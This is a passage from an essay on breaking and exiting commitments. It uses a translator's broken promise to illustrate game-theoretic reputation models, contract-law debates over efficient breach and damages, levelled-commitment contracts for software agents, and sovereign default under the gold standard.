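Critics reply that a commitment you can withdraw is only a statement of intent, and that Carla would rather make a binding one. But she loses nothing by using the register, because her decision becomes final before Dan's does. The delay mainly helps Dan, who committed without knowing that Carla already had.

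Making everyone use the register is harder. A driver who can still throw his actual steering wheel out of the window may prefer to do that. A driver could also announce her decision publicly and pay a trusted agent to submit it, which would make her commitment credible before the deadline. A driver who wants a reputation for toughness may dare even when he registered second.

A delay also helps only with what the parties discover before it ends. A week's delay would have given the translator time to find the other offers in her inbox. To allow for a court ruling in the third month, she and the client would have had to keep the promise revocable for so long that he could hardly have relied on it.

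## Game-theoretic models of reputation and flexibility

Once the translator's promise is final and the client won't release her, a purely selfish choice depends on whether breaking it would save her more than she would lose in future trust. The hard part is estimating that loss, which depends on what clients can see and what they conclude from it. Economists have several models of this, and their implications differ considerably because they rest on different assumptions about what people can observe.

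### When a breach pays

Suppose that the translator's good name brings her an extra 1,000 a year, starting next year. She values each year's income at 0.9 times the same income a year earlier, perhaps because there is a one in ten chance each year that she will leave the trade. Her good name is then worth

1,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 1,000 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9,000.

If she leaves and pays the client nothing, she saves the 5,000 that the book would cost her. She comes out ahead only if leaving destroys less than 5/9 of her good name, which is worth 9,000. If she leaves and covers the client's extra cost of 2,000, she saves 3,000 and comes out ahead only if leaving destroys less than 1/3 of her good name. Compensating him is better than paying nothing if it preserves more than an extra 2/9 of her good name, which is worth 2,000.

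For example, leaving without paying compensation might destroy 60% of her good name, and leaving with compensation 30%. Leaving without paying would then cost her 5,400 in lost trust. Leaving with compensation would cost her 4,700 (2,000 in compensation and 2,700 in lost trust), slightly less than the 5,000 she loses by doing the book, so she should leave and compensate. But if leaving with compensation destroyed 40% of her good name, it would cost her 5,600, and she should do the book.

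If she plans to retire, she has less to lose.

| Years of work left | Value of her good name | Paying nothing beats keeping if it destroys less than | Compensating beats keeping if it destroys less than | Compensating beats paying nothing if it preserves an extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed end | 9,000 | 56% | 33% | 22% |
| 10 | 5,862 | 85% | 51% | 34% |
| 5 | 3,686 | always | 81% | 54% |
| 3 | 2,439 | always | always | 82% |

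If she has seven years or fewer left before she retires, her reputation is worth less than the 5,000 she saves by walking out. A client who knows she is about to retire would do well to hold back part of the fee until she delivers.

A breach is even more tempting when it may go unnoticed. If nobody finds out, handing in a rushed draft leaves her 6,000 better off than doing the book properly. Even if discovery would destroy her reputation completely, she can expect to come out ahead as long as the chance of discovery is below 2/3. At a 10% chance, her expected loss from discovery is only 900. Fear for her reputation therefore gives her very little reason to be honest with a client who can't judge her work, and any good reason must come from something other than reputation.

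### What other people infer from a breach

Breaking a promise can do the promisor more harm than they expect. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) gives the example of the investment bank First Boston, which paid its staff lower bonuses in the early 1990s than it had promised. Many of its key people, including some who had spent their whole careers there, left for its rival Merrill Lynch.

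How far trust falls depends on who usually breaks promises. Suppose clients believe that 80% of translators are reliable and the rest are opportunists. When a promise becomes costly, reliable translators break it 5% of the time and opportunists 50%. After a breach, the probability that the translator is reliable falls from 80% to

(0.8 × 0.05)/(0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.04/0.14 ≈ 29%.

Now suppose that nine in ten reliable translators who break a promise pay compensation, but only two in ten opportunists do. The probability that a translator is reliable is then about 64% if she pays and 5% if she doesn't. Paying restores so much trust because few opportunists do it. If opportunists paid just as often, the probability would stay at 29% whether she paid or not, though paying would still give this client his 2,000.

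By the same reasoning, keeping a promise impresses people only if they know it was hard to keep. The client can't see the 9,000 of work the translator is turning down, so if she translates the book without mentioning it, he may not trust her any more than before.

People also draw conclusions about ability. *Rashness, Reputation, and Reappointment* (Glazer, 2002) describes an executive whose employer can't tell how able he is. Able executives can solve problems at low cost, so they act more often, and a less able one may act just to resemble them. In one example, acting costs the employer 1 and waiting costs 0.75 on average, but an executive of low ability who can't tell whether the problem is real still acts 88% of the time. Glazer also cites research on managers who stick to their old policies to look able. The translator may likewise finish the book to avoid looking unable to manage her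 diary, but she has much less to hide once the client knows that she misjudged her workload.

### A reputation for one fixed act and a reputation for honesty

Many models of reputation include commitment types, players who always act the same way even when another action would be better for them. For example, one type of shop might always sell good products. If customers think there is even a small chance that a shop is this type, an ordinary shop has a reason to imitate it, because each good sale makes customers a little more confident that the shop is this type. But one bad sale, whatever the reason, proves that the shop isn't a commitment type.

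Fixed behaviour of this kind reduces average earnings when costs vary. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm that supplies good quality to a trusting customer earns 1 in a cheap month and loses 1 in an expensive one. Supplying poor quality earns it 2 if the customer trusts it and 0 if not. If 80% of months are cheap, a firm that always supplies good quality averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It would average 0.8 if it could supply good quality in cheap months and credibly warn customers in expensive ones, because it would then earn 0 in an expensive month instead of losing 1.

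A reputation for honesty makes this possible. In the model, the firm learns its costs each month, announces what it will supply and then acts. An honest firm announces whatever suits it but always follows through, while an opportunistic firm may not. Customers see this month's announcement and whether the firm kept its word in earlier months, but never the firm's costs.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient enough firm does nearly as well as if customers believed everything it announced. This holds in every equilibrium, that is, whenever nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour. They assume that each quality is occasionally the only one the firm can supply, for instance because an inspector is present or a key worker is ill. If this happens 1% of the time for each quality, a very patient firm is guaranteed about 0.78 a month in the example.

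To see why, suppose that a customer doubts an announcement and the firm then does what it announced. Later customers become more confident that the firm is honest, because an opportunist would quite likely have cheated. This can happen only a limited number of times before customers start to believe the firm's announcements. The expected number is at most −log(*π*)/*D*, where *π* is the initial probability that the firm is honest and *D* measures how much customers learn each time. If *π* is 1% and *D* is 0.1, the expected number of bad months is at most about 46, which a patient firm can tolerate.

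The argument can fail if both qualities are always available. Customers might then believe that only an opportunist would promise good quality. An honest firm that knows this will announce poor quality and supply it, so customers never find out they were wrong, and the firm earns 0. Occasional constraints prevent this by forcing even honest firms to make every kind of announcement sometimes.

In this model, a firm has flexibility before it makes a promise, because it can look at its costs and then decide what to announce. An honest firm has none afterwards. The translator made her promise before she knew what it would cost, so the model doesn't justify breaking it. It suggests that she could have built an equally good reputation by promising less, or by checking her inbox before she promised.

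Fudenberg and colleagues extend the result to people who must promise before they know what they will be able to do, so an honest person sometimes has to break her word. As long as this is rare, and honest people occasionally make each possible announcement by accident, she still does nearly as well. An illness that made translating impossible would fit this version, but better-paid work would not, because the translator could still do the book.

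### Records that leave out the reason

The Better Business Bureau collects complaints about American companies. It can tell customers how many complaints a company has received, but not how tempting each breach was. *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2010) studies how people behave under such a system.

In each round of Aperjis and colleagues' model, a person decides whether to trust a stranger. If he trusts her and she behaves well, both get 1. If she betrays him, he loses 1 and she gets 1 + *x*, where *x* is the strength of her temptation in that round. She sees *x* before she decides, but nobody else ever does. A betrayal normally adds a black mark to her record, and people stop trusting her once she has a certain number. They assume that everyone is equally moral, so people can't learn about her character from the marks, which only affect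 how she will be treated later.

Let *v*(*b*) be the value of her future with *b* marks, *s* the probability that she stays in business for another round, *r* the chance that a betrayal goes unrecorded and *q* the chance that good behaviour earns her a mark by mistake. She betrays if

*x* > *s*(1 − *r* − *q*)[*v*(*b*) − *v*(*b* + 1)].

This is the translator's break-even calculation again. The right-hand side is the loss she expects from one more mark on her record. That loss is smaller if the record is unreliable or if she may soon leave the business.

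People with more marks behave better. In one example, *x* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, *s* is 0.95 and the record is always accurate. If others stop trusting someone once she has four marks, the equations give these chances of betrayal.

| Marks so far | Betrays if the temptation exceeds | Chance of betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 45% |
| 1 | 12.4 | 38% |
| 2 | 14.4 | 28% |
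| 3 | 19.3 | 4% |

The first mark uses up one of her several chances, while the last ends her career. Tennis players similarly hit a hard first serve and a cautious second one. In her case, the people who have to trust her would prefer to stop doing so after one betrayal, but she would prefer them to allow all four.

So a translator with a clean record might reasonably accept one mark to escape an unusually bad promise, and should then be more careful. But this conclusion depends heavily on assuming that everyone has the same character. If clients think that some translators are opportunists, a first mark may do the most damage, because it leads them to suspect that she is one. Differences in character also make evidence from real records hard to interpret. Under California's three-strikes law, people with two convictions have the most to fear from committing another crime, but they may also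 be more inclined to crime than others.

This kind of record also discourages compensation. If the client will complain whether or not she pays him, paying the 2,000 does nothing for her reputation with people who see only the complaint. Paying helps if he then doesn't complain, or if clients can read about what she did. Otherwise, a complaint that resulted from a court ruling would count against her as much as one that resulted from a careless promise.

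### Giving way in one of several disputes

A firm that is negotiating with two unions may find that it can't give way to only one of them. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) compares this situation with Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's standard model of two sides bargaining alone. Each side insists on the larger share and may be a commitment type that never gives way. An ordinary bargainer can give way at any time, and everyone loses from delay.

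Suppose each dispute is over 100, and the side that gives way gets 30 while the other gets 70. The large union has a 45% chance of being a commitment type, the firm 10% and the small union 5%. If the two sets of talks are separate, the weaker side in each gives way immediately with a probability of one minus the ratio of its chance of being a commitment type to the other side's. The small union therefore gives way to the firm immediately half the time (1 − 5/10). The firm expects 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 from the small union and 30 from the large one, or 80 in all.

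Now suppose that each union can watch the other's talks, and that the firm is either a commitment type in both disputes or in neither. Once the firm gives way to one union, the other knows that it isn't a commitment type and will hold out until it gives way again. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser show that the firm then gives way to the other union immediately. By their formulas, the firm gives way to both unions at the start a third of the time and expects only 60. The small union expects about 43, up from 30, and the large union does worse than before.

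The small union benefits because the large union can wait. While the firm holds out, it delays both settlements, but at first only the small union might give way, so the small union must do so at twice the rate it would in separate talks to make waiting worthwhile for the firm. Because of this higher rate, holding out soon makes the small union look tough, and it no longer needs to give way at the start. The firm now looks weak by comparison, and its reputation can catch up only if it sometimes gives way at the start, so that holding out beyond that point is stronger evidence that it is tough.

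If the firm is at least as likely as either union to be a commitment type, linking the talks doesn't change what anyone gets. But when outsiders know only that the parties have reached a deal, and not who gave way, they suspect that the firm did. The firm can then do worse than in separate talks, even if all three started with equal reputations.

Someone who backs down from a bad commitment may therefore lose every other position that rests on the same reputation. If the translator's other clients hear that she has left this book, they may also wonder whether she will leave theirs. But a commitment type in this model never gives way for any reason, so the firm can't explain that one dispute is special. The translator can point to the court ruling, so her other clients have less reason to fear that she will leave them over something smaller. The model is also about threats to hold out, where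 giving way benefits the other side, and doesn't cover broken promises that leave the other side worse off.

### Reliability that nobody can see

Some people have less to gain from breaking their word than others, but they can't always prove it. Li (2026) argues in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* that under certain conditions, having less to gain doesn't benefit people who can't prove it.

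Li's main example is a company that borrows from an investor. The company offers an interest rate, and the investor then decides how much to lend. Every unit he lends is worth 2 to the company, and each further unit costs him more to provide. If the company doesn't repay, a court gives him all its assets, and only the company knows what they are worth. A company with few assets therefore loses little by defaulting.

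If everyone knows that the company has assets of at least 0.75, it can offer a rate of 50%, borrow 0.5 and earn 0.25. If everyone knows that it has only 0.1, it can credibly offer about 9% and earns about 0.083. Li finds that when nobody can see the assets, both kinds of company offer 9% and earn 0.083.

Rich and poor companies might try to do better by all offering 50% interest, but that arrangement wouldn't last. Suppose 80% of companies are rich, in which case the investor lends 0.2. The rich companies repay and earn 0.1, while the poor ones default and earn 0.3. A rich company could instead offer just under 20%. If the investor were sure of repayment, he would still lend almost 0.2, and the company would earn about 0.16 because it would pay less interest. A poor company wouldn't want to switch, since it would borrow slightly less and doesn't intend to pay interest anyway. The investor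 should therefore conclude that the new offer comes from a rich company, so the rich companies leave the 50% arrangement. Once that arrangement has collapsed, the poor companies would copy the lower offer and default, so it wouldn't last either. The only terms that last are ones that even the poorest company would honour.

This result depends on how people interpret surprising offers. Li assumes that the investor never attributes an offer to a kind of company that would lose by making it, whatever the investor believed. This rule is called the Intuitive Criterion. Without this assumption, the 50% arrangement can survive, and it leaves both kinds of company and the investor better off than the 9% arrangement. Real investors may not reason so carefully. The model also covers only a single deal. Li notes that earlier papers on repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion, because each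 side's credibility in such relationships depends on wanting them to continue. Gauthier's cooperators could also do well only because others often recognised them.

In Li's model, a guarantee helps only if it improves the worst case the other side has to consider. A credit rating, for example, lets a company borrow on the terms that suit the weakest company with the same rating. This matters when replacing a bad commitment with a better one. If the translator asks for three more months, her determination to meet the new deadline will do little to reassure a client who can't see it. A deposit that she loses if she is late again would help more, because it gives even an unreliable translator a reason to finish on time.

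Li's argument gives the translator no excuse to break her old promise. Before making an offer, every company in the model knows how tempted it will be to go back on it, and all of them keep their word. The translator discovered her temptation only after the client had agreed to terms that assumed she would stay.

### Demands that are costly to withdraw

Bargainers sometimes make it painful for themselves to back down. *Commitment Tactics* (2009) quotes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which union officials who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 stir up their members before the talks. The management knows that an official who then accepts $1.60 may lose his job.

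Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, models two people who each demand a share of a cake and can later back down at a cost. Under certain assumptions about these costs, there is only one equilibrium, and a person's share is larger when each further step of backing down would cost them more. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler rules. Both people make demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the cake, each person either sticks to their demand or accepts what the other has left them. If both stick to their demands, neither gets anything.

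Let *k*₁ and *k*₂ be what each person loses for every unit by which they fall short of their demand. In equilibrium, the demands *z*₁ and *z*₂ add up to exactly one cake, and

*k*₂/(1 + *k*₁) ≤ *z*₂/*z*₁ ≤ (1 + *k*₂)/*k*₁.

If both costs are 1, each person gets between a third and two thirds of the cake. If the first person's cost rises to 3, she gets between 60% and 80%. She can demand more because the other person knows that she would rather have no deal than back down a long way. But if she demands nearly everything, she leaves him so little that he would also rather have no deal, and then she has to give way.

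Suppose a union leader has demanded 70 out of 100, and management insists on keeping 60, which leaves him 40. To accept, he has to concede 30. If he loses 1 for each unit he concedes, accepting leaves him with 40 − 30 = 10, which is better than nothing. If he loses 2 for each unit, accepting would leave him with 40 − 60 = −20, so he holds out and gets nothing. The larger penalty for conceding was supposed to strengthen his position, but it keeps him from accepting a deal.

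In the models by Muthoo and Dutta, both sides know what backing down would cost, so in equilibrium they choose compatible demands. Chlass and Miettinen note that when the costs are known and backing down is a choice, commitments usually change who gets what without wasting anything. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, as Dutta describes it, people instead learn the cost of backing down only after they have made their demands, and each learns only their own cost. Both may then find backing down too costly, and a deal that would have suited them both falls through.

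Crawford's version better fits someone who regrets a demand. Once a leader has failed to get 70, the penalty for withdrawing no longer helps him in these talks, so he should look for ways to reduce it. He might persuade his members that new figures from the company justify a lower wage, or ask the management for a concession on holidays that he can present as a victory. If he finds an excuse too easily, the management will expect him to find another next year and will take his next demand less seriously.

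## Rules for getting out in contract law and public debt

Backing out of a commitment does less damage when the parties have agreed beforehand how either may leave. Some exit clauses let a party leave for any reason if it pays, as when a gym lets members cancel for a fee. Others let a party leave without paying, but only for an agreed excuse, as when the gym releases anyone who brings a doctor's letter. Contract law relies mainly on payment. Governments that borrow have relied more on excuses, and courts cannot easily force them to repay.

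### Expectation damages and efficient breach

If the translator quits and the client sues, an English or American court will very rarely order her to translate the book and will normally award expectation damages instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* explains that these put the promisee in as good a position as if the promisor had performed, not merely back where he was before the promise. Here she would pay the client's extra cost of 2,000. If he had paid her in advance, she would also have to return the 4,000, but her choice would be the same.

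Leaving the contract saves her 5,000 and costs her 2,000 in damages. She is 3,000 better off than if she had done the book, and the client is no worse off. Economists call this an efficient breach. Because she has to pay for the client's loss, she leaves only when she gains more than he loses.

This design also solves a problem that came up earlier, when the client couldn't tell an offer of 9,000 from one of 4,100 and so paid very little for a promise with exceptions. Suppose she owes him 2,000 whenever she leaves, whatever the reason. She won't leave for 4,100, because she would give up her 4,000 fee and pay 2,000 to get it. She will still leave for 9,000, which comes one spring in five. Her average income is then

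0.8 × 4,000 + 0.2 × (9,000 − 2,000) = 4,600.

She earned the same amount when the client could check every offer. He spends 4,000 each spring whether she stays or leaves, and he never needs to see her inbox.

### Who gets the 3,000?

Efficient breach is a popular justification for expectation damages. In *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, Markovits and Schwartz (2011) support these damages but call the theory vacuous. They point out that the parties will reach the efficient result under any rule if bargaining is cheap and both know the facts.

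If courts always ordered specific performance, the translator would have to do the book unless the client released her. She would offer him between 2,000 and 5,000 for her release, and he would accept. If courts instead ordered disgorgement, she would have to hand over whatever she gained by leaving, which is the full 5,000. She might as well stay, so he would have to offer her a share to get her to leave. Under all three rules, the replacement translates the book, and the translator and client save 3,000 between them. The rule affects only how they divide it. Expectation damages give it all to the translator, which seems unfair to many critics, since she broke the contract.

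Markovits and Schwartz reply that the client gets his share through the price. Leaving saves 3,000 one spring in five, or 600 a year on average. If the client could insist on performance and then bargain for half of the saving, he would gain 300 a year. In a competitive market, translators would charge him 300 more for the book, which would cancel his gain. The client and translator would also have to haggle every time she wanted to leave. If that took up 500 worth of their time, they would lose 100 a year on average compared with using a known price for leaving.

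This argument works for clients who regularly hire translators and know roughly how often translators quit. Someone who commissions one book in his life and has never heard of expectation damages probably didn't negotiate a discount to account for them.

### Shiffrin's objection

In American law, a contract is a promise that courts will enforce. In *The Divergence of Contract and Promise*, Shiffrin argues that courts treat breaking one far more mildly than morality does. Most people think someone who promises to do something should do it rather than pay compensation, unless the promisee agrees to that, but courts usually order only payment. They don't award punitive damages for a deliberate breach, even if the parties agreed to them in the contract.

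The client must also limit his losses, a duty that lawyers call mitigation. If he could easily have found a replacement and didn't, he can't claim for the delay. Shiffrin thinks this is backwards, because the translator caused the problem and should normally look for the substitute herself. Shiffrin also objects to the rule that damages cover only losses the promisor could reasonably have foreseen when she made the contract. Suppose the client tells the translator in April that he has booked an expensive launch party, and she walks out in May. She knew what leaving would cost him, but she may not have to pay for the party if she couldn't have foreseen it when she made the contract in March.

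Shiffrin objects to the argument from efficiency. She thinks a decent person cannot both believe that it is wrong to break a promise for a better offer and support a rule because it encourages people to do so. She doesn't claim that courts must enforce morality. They may have other good reasons for awarding money, such as the expense of supervising a resentful translator and the unpleasantness of forcing someone to work.

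Shiffrin (2012) points out in *Must I Mean What You Think I Should Have Said?* that the client could not have made the translator take the job without her consent, even if it would have made her richer. Shiffrin asks why the translator should then be able to force the client to accept money and look for somebody else, just because he ends up no poorer.

Given this objection, the fact that a court would let the translator out of the contract for 2,000 doesn't settle whether she has treated the client properly. The objection doesn't change the figures or show that courts should start ordering people to translate books.

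### Did she promise to translate, or to translate or pay?

One reply to Shiffrin is that the translator doesn't break her promise. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't. Markovits and Schwartz develop this into the dual performance hypothesis. On their view, a typical contract is a promise either to supply the goods or services or to pay the other side what it would have gained from them. A translator who leaves and pays has then kept her promise, and the client agreed to this option when he accepted the lower price.

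Shiffrin answers that, to win in court, the client only has to show that the translator didn't translate the book. If paying were another way to keep the contract, he would also have to show that she didn't pay. Shiffrin adds that people can prefer a certain remedy without making it part of what they promise. A reader may think fines are a sensible way to deal with overdue library books, for example, without having promised "to return the book or pay the fine". In her earlier article, Shiffrin also doubts that saying you'll do something unless a better offer comes along can be a promise, since it only states an intention.

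Two firms whose lawyers know the rules may well mean "deliver or pay" when they write "deliver". The translator and her client are much less likely to have meant that if neither of them mentioned paying. They could easily have written it down, and then she would have had an exit clause without having to interpret the agreement.

Other critics question the comparison between contracts and promises. *The Convergence of Contract and Promise* agrees with much of Shiffrin's article but denies that awarding damages instead of ordering performance departs from the morality of promising. *What's Morality Got To Do With It?* doubts that moral rules developed mostly for favours between individuals tell us much about business deals between strangers, and suggests that contracts and promises may share little more than a word.

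### What the parties would have agreed

Shavell (2009) gives a more ambitious reply in *Why Breach of Contract May Not Be Immoral*. He points out that contracts leave out almost everything that could go wrong, because covering every unlikely event would take too long. For example, someone who agrees to clear snow from a driveway all winter doesn't usually say what happens if a thief takes his equipment. Shavell proposes that when a contract doesn't mention an event, the moral duty is whatever the parties would have agreed to if they had discussed it, as long as they know what that is.

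He then argues that the buyer and seller would have required the work only if it cost the seller less than it was worth to the buyer. Suppose that after a theft, clearing the snow would cost the seller $300 and be worth $100 to the buyer. Compared with a contract that made the seller clear it, one that excused him but had him pay the buyer $110 would leave her $10 better off and save him $190. The two contracts are the same except after a theft, so two sensible people would both prefer the second.

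An outsider can't easily see what the work would cost the seller. But if he breaches and pays full damages, which equal the work's value to the buyer, the work must cost more than it is worth to the buyer. Shavell concludes that a breach is not immoral when the person responsible pays expectation damages in full. If clearing the snow is worth $200 to the buyer and the seller has to pay only $50, a breach is much weaker evidence that the work would cost more than it is worth. He would breach whenever the work cost him more than $50, even if it cost $120 and a complete contract would have required him to do it.

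The translator may leave by this reasoning. If she had asked the client in March what should happen if other work worth 9,000 turned up, both could have gained from a clause that let her leave. The test resembles the one Macé and colleagues proposed for unforeseen possibilities, but it concerns both parties, so the translator can't satisfy it by deciding alone what a reasonable promise would have been.

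Shavell recognises that his argument assumes both sides knew the same things when they made the contract. Shiffrin points out that the snow-clearer is likely to know more about the risks to his equipment, and so may have a duty to raise them. Shavell replies that he left such cases aside and would have reached different conclusions about them. His defence therefore covers the translator who took a fair gamble much better than the one who had the offers in her inbox. Most people also don't share his view. In a small survey he ran, respondents on average thought that breaking a contract was unethical, though somewhat less so when he prompted them to consider what a complete contract would have said.

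The damages courts actually award are often too low. Courts hesitate to compensate for losses that are hard to measure, exclude those that nobody could foresee, and award little for long delays. American courts also don't normally make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. Shavell gives the example of a lawyer who charges $250 an hour and needs only twenty hours, for a total of $5,000. The translator's client wouldn't spend that to recover 2,000, so he can't credibly threaten to sue. In practice, the translator decides whether he gets his money. If she pays without being forced to, she meets Shavell's condition, but the legal rule alone gives her almost no reason to do so.

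### The value of changing one's mind

Shavell's sellers back out because their costs have risen. People also back out because they no longer want what they once did, and Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that this reason deserves more respect than it gets. Philosophers often say that promising increases our autonomy because it lets us decide for ourselves what we owe to others. Bagchi agrees but thinks they overlook how promises also limit autonomy. After making a promise, people revise their values and plans as they learn more, and acting on the revised values is as much a part of running one's own life as making the promise was.

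Bagchi considers two ways in which the legal philosopher Dori Kimel tried to reconcile promising with changes of mind. A person can hedge her promises, and friends often have a duty to release each other from promises that turn out badly. Bagchi replies that someone who has no doubts won't think of hedging. A friend's duty to release her also depends on her having a reason that the friend can recognise. If she has simply come to care about different things, the friend may not see one.

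Bagchi concludes that promising inevitably favours steady people. Those who value their freedom more can make fewer promises, but nobody can easily live without a job, a home or a bank account, all of which involve contracts. She therefore thinks that a liberal state should not use contract law to favour steadiness as a personal ideal.

Bagchi finds that American law already leaves room for fickle people. Mitigation reduces what they have to pay, bankruptcy gives them a fresh start, and courts don't treat an agreement to agree later as binding. Shiffrin considers it distasteful that mitigation requires the party who was let down to find a replacement, but Bagchi sees merit in the rule because it makes changing course cheaper. She even counts low damages as an accommodation, although there the other party bears the cost.

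Bagchi says that an interest in changing our minds gives us no right to harm others. If the translator has lost her taste for long books, a court should not make her finish this one for the good of her character, but her client's loss is still a reason to make her pay. Bagchi's argument therefore supports letting people leave a contract if they pay a fair price, but not letting them leave without paying.

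### When a mistake or a change excuses a party altogether

Courts occasionally release people from a contract without payment. Common law judges may set aside a contract if both parties were wrong about something basic to it, such as whether the painting being sold still existed. They may also excuse a party if an event that both had assumed would not happen makes performance impossible or extremely impracticable. Neither excuse helps a party who took on the risk, and courts hardly ever excuse a party just because the deal became less profitable.

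English law draws a related line for people who want their money back. Sheehan (2015), in *Mistake, Failure of Consideration and the Planning Theory of Intention*, distinguishes a mistake from a misprediction. A mistake is a belief that someone could in principle have shown to be false at the time. For example, a person who pays a bill she has already paid makes a mistake, and she can usually recover the money. If she books a seaside cottage because she expects sunshine and it rains, she has only mispredicted the weather and normally can't get her money back.

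Of the four translators described at the start, the one who gambled and lost clearly mispredicted, as did the one who didn't expect rates to rise. The one who ignored her inbox made a mistake, since the offers were already there, but a court would be unlikely to release her because the client didn't share the mistake and she could have corrected it in a minute. The fourth would probably not be released either, because the court ruling that nobody foresaw gives her something better to do but doesn't stop her from translating.

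Contract law can be stricter about excuses than ordinary morality. Shiffrin mentions Bernard Williams's view that people who have made informal promises should adjust to each other when keeping them becomes unexpectedly hard. Courts instead leave the burden with whichever party bore the risk. They can be this strict because a party without an excuse can still get out by paying damages.

### Software agents that can leave for a fee

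In 1996, the computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed levelled commitment contracts for programs that make deals on behalf of their owners. Teague and Sonenberg's *Investigating Commitment Flexibility in Multi-Agent Contracts* explains that either party can leave such a contract by paying a penalty fixed in advance. This lets a program respond to events after it makes a deal, without anyone having to ask a court to estimate the loss.

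Sandholm and Lesser saw that a party may do better to wait than to leave, even when a better offer is worth more than the penalty for leaving. If the other party leaves first, the one who waited can take the better offer without paying a penalty, and also collects the other party's penalty.

Suppose program A has agreed to deliver a load for program B. A then gets an offer that would earn it *x* more than this contract. A decides first whether to leave, and if it stays, B decides. Let *a* be A's penalty, *b* be B's penalty and *g* be the chance that B will leave. Suppose also that A's offer stays open until B has decided. If A leaves, it gains *x* − *a*. If it waits, it gains *x* + *b* with probability *g* and nothing otherwise. So A should leave when

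*x* − *a* > *g*(*x* + *b*), which is the same as *x* > (*a* + *gb*)/(1 − *g*).

If both penalties are 20 and B leaves a quarter of the time, A should leave only for an offer worth more than 25/0.75 ≈ 33. With an offer worth 30, A would gain 10 by leaving now, but it can expect 0.25 × (30 + 20) = 12.5 by waiting for B to leave and pay the penalty. If B behaves the same way, each may stay in a contract that both would like to end.

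Suppose A's departure costs B 20 unless B wanted to leave anyway. An ordinary court would set A's penalty at 20, the amount of the loss, and A would then turn down offers between 20 and 33 that would have made the two of them better off in total. If A's penalty is cut to 10 while B's stays at 20, A leaves for any offer above (10 + 5)/0.75 = 20. But B then gets only 10 for a loss of 20, so A must give B a better price for the delivery at the outset, which means the penalties and the price have to be chosen together.

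Sandholm and Lesser showed that even when both parties wait strategically, these contracts can leave both better off on average than fully binding ones. Such contracts can also allow some deals that neither party would accept if it could never leave.

In Teague and Sonenberg's work, a program may consider both how leaving would affect its own reputation and how reliably others have behaved. Suppose other programs treat every departure as a sign of unreliability, even when the party that leaves has paid, and A expects to lose 8 in later business. Its total cost of leaving is then 18 rather than 10. By the formula above, it will refuse any offer below 23/0.75 ≈ 31, so the lower penalty has almost no effect. For a paid exit to work as intended, others have to treat someone who pays and leaves as having kept the contract. A party that waits for the other to leave damages its reputation very little,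 because nobody can see that it was waiting.

### Excusable default

A fee for leaving is of little use to someone who has no money. The translator can pay 2,000 because she is leaving for better-paid work. A government usually stops paying its debts because a war, a slump or a failed harvest has emptied the treasury, so it can't compensate its creditors when it needs to get out of its commitment.

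*Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck, 1988) argues that lenders expect governments to pay less in bad times, even though a government bond promises the same payment whatever happens. In the model, both sides know this, and the interest rate reflects it. Lenders excuse a default and go on lending if they accept the government's reason for it. Otherwise, they regard the refusal to pay as repudiation and stop trusting the government.

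For example, suppose lenders want 105 back on average for every 100 they lend for a year. One year in ten the harvest fails, and the government can then pay only 60. They will ask for a repayment *R* in good years such that

0.9*R* + 0.1 × 60 = 105, which gives *R* = 110.

In a bad year, lenders who put in 100 get back 60 instead of the promised 110, but over many years they average the 5% return they wanted. The government pays 10% interest in other years, and the extra 5% works like an insurance premium. If it borrowed only what it could repay even in a bad year, it could raise just 57 (60 divided by 1.05) instead of 100.

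The government is tempted in a good year, when falsely claiming that the harvest had failed would save it 50. If lenders can check the harvest, a false claim is a repudiation, and the government has to weigh 50 now against the value of borrowing on good terms in future. If they can't, the government can make the claim every year, so lenders would expect to get back at most 60 and wouldn't lend 100 at any interest rate.

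So a government can break the literal terms of its bonds without harming its reputation if lenders anticipated the excuse and can confirm that it has occurred. But the translator's client set the fee on the assumption that she would always deliver. He received no premium for the risk that she wouldn't, so she can't claim afterwards that he had insured her against it.

### The gold standard as a rule with an exception

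Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. This stopped it from printing money whenever it was short, which reassured people who held its notes and bonds. But a government that could never print money might lose a war. *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995), by Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland, describes how a government could suspend the exchange in a serious emergency, above all a major war, on the understanding that it would resume afterwards at the old rate (the old parity).

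Britain suspended payments in gold in 1797, during its wars with revolutionary France, and resumed them at the old parity in 1821. The United States suspended them during the Civil War and resumed them at the old parity in 1879. Bordo and Kydland see these episodes as consistent with the gold standard rule. People can easily tell whether a country is at war, and a government is unlikely to start a war just to avoid paying in gold.

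The return to the old parity made the exception believable. Suppose a note for 100 falls to 80 in gold during a war. If people expect the government to resume at 100, they have a reason to hold the note and to lend more. If it resumes at 80, they lose a fifth of their money and will expect the same in the next war. Resuming at the old rate also shows that the government didn't use the emergency as a pretext for a permanent devaluation.

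Keeping the second half of the promise, to return to gold at the old rate, could be very painful because prices had usually risen during the war and had to come down again. Britain went back to gold at the pre-war parity in 1925. Many economists blame that decision for years of weak exports and unemployment, and Britain abandoned gold in 1931, in peacetime. An exit clause can therefore contain a bad commitment of its own. The rule defined when a government could leave but had no exception for a war so costly that returning at the old rate would do serious harm.

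### Do lenders punish larger losses?

If lenders judge defaults by their excuses, a government with a good excuse should be able to borrow again on reasonable terms. Many early studies did find that defaults had only small and brief effects on later borrowing. Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch (2013), in *Sovereign Defaults: The Price of Haircuts*, thought these studies had missed something by treating all defaults alike, whether a government cut its debts by a tenth or by nine tenths.

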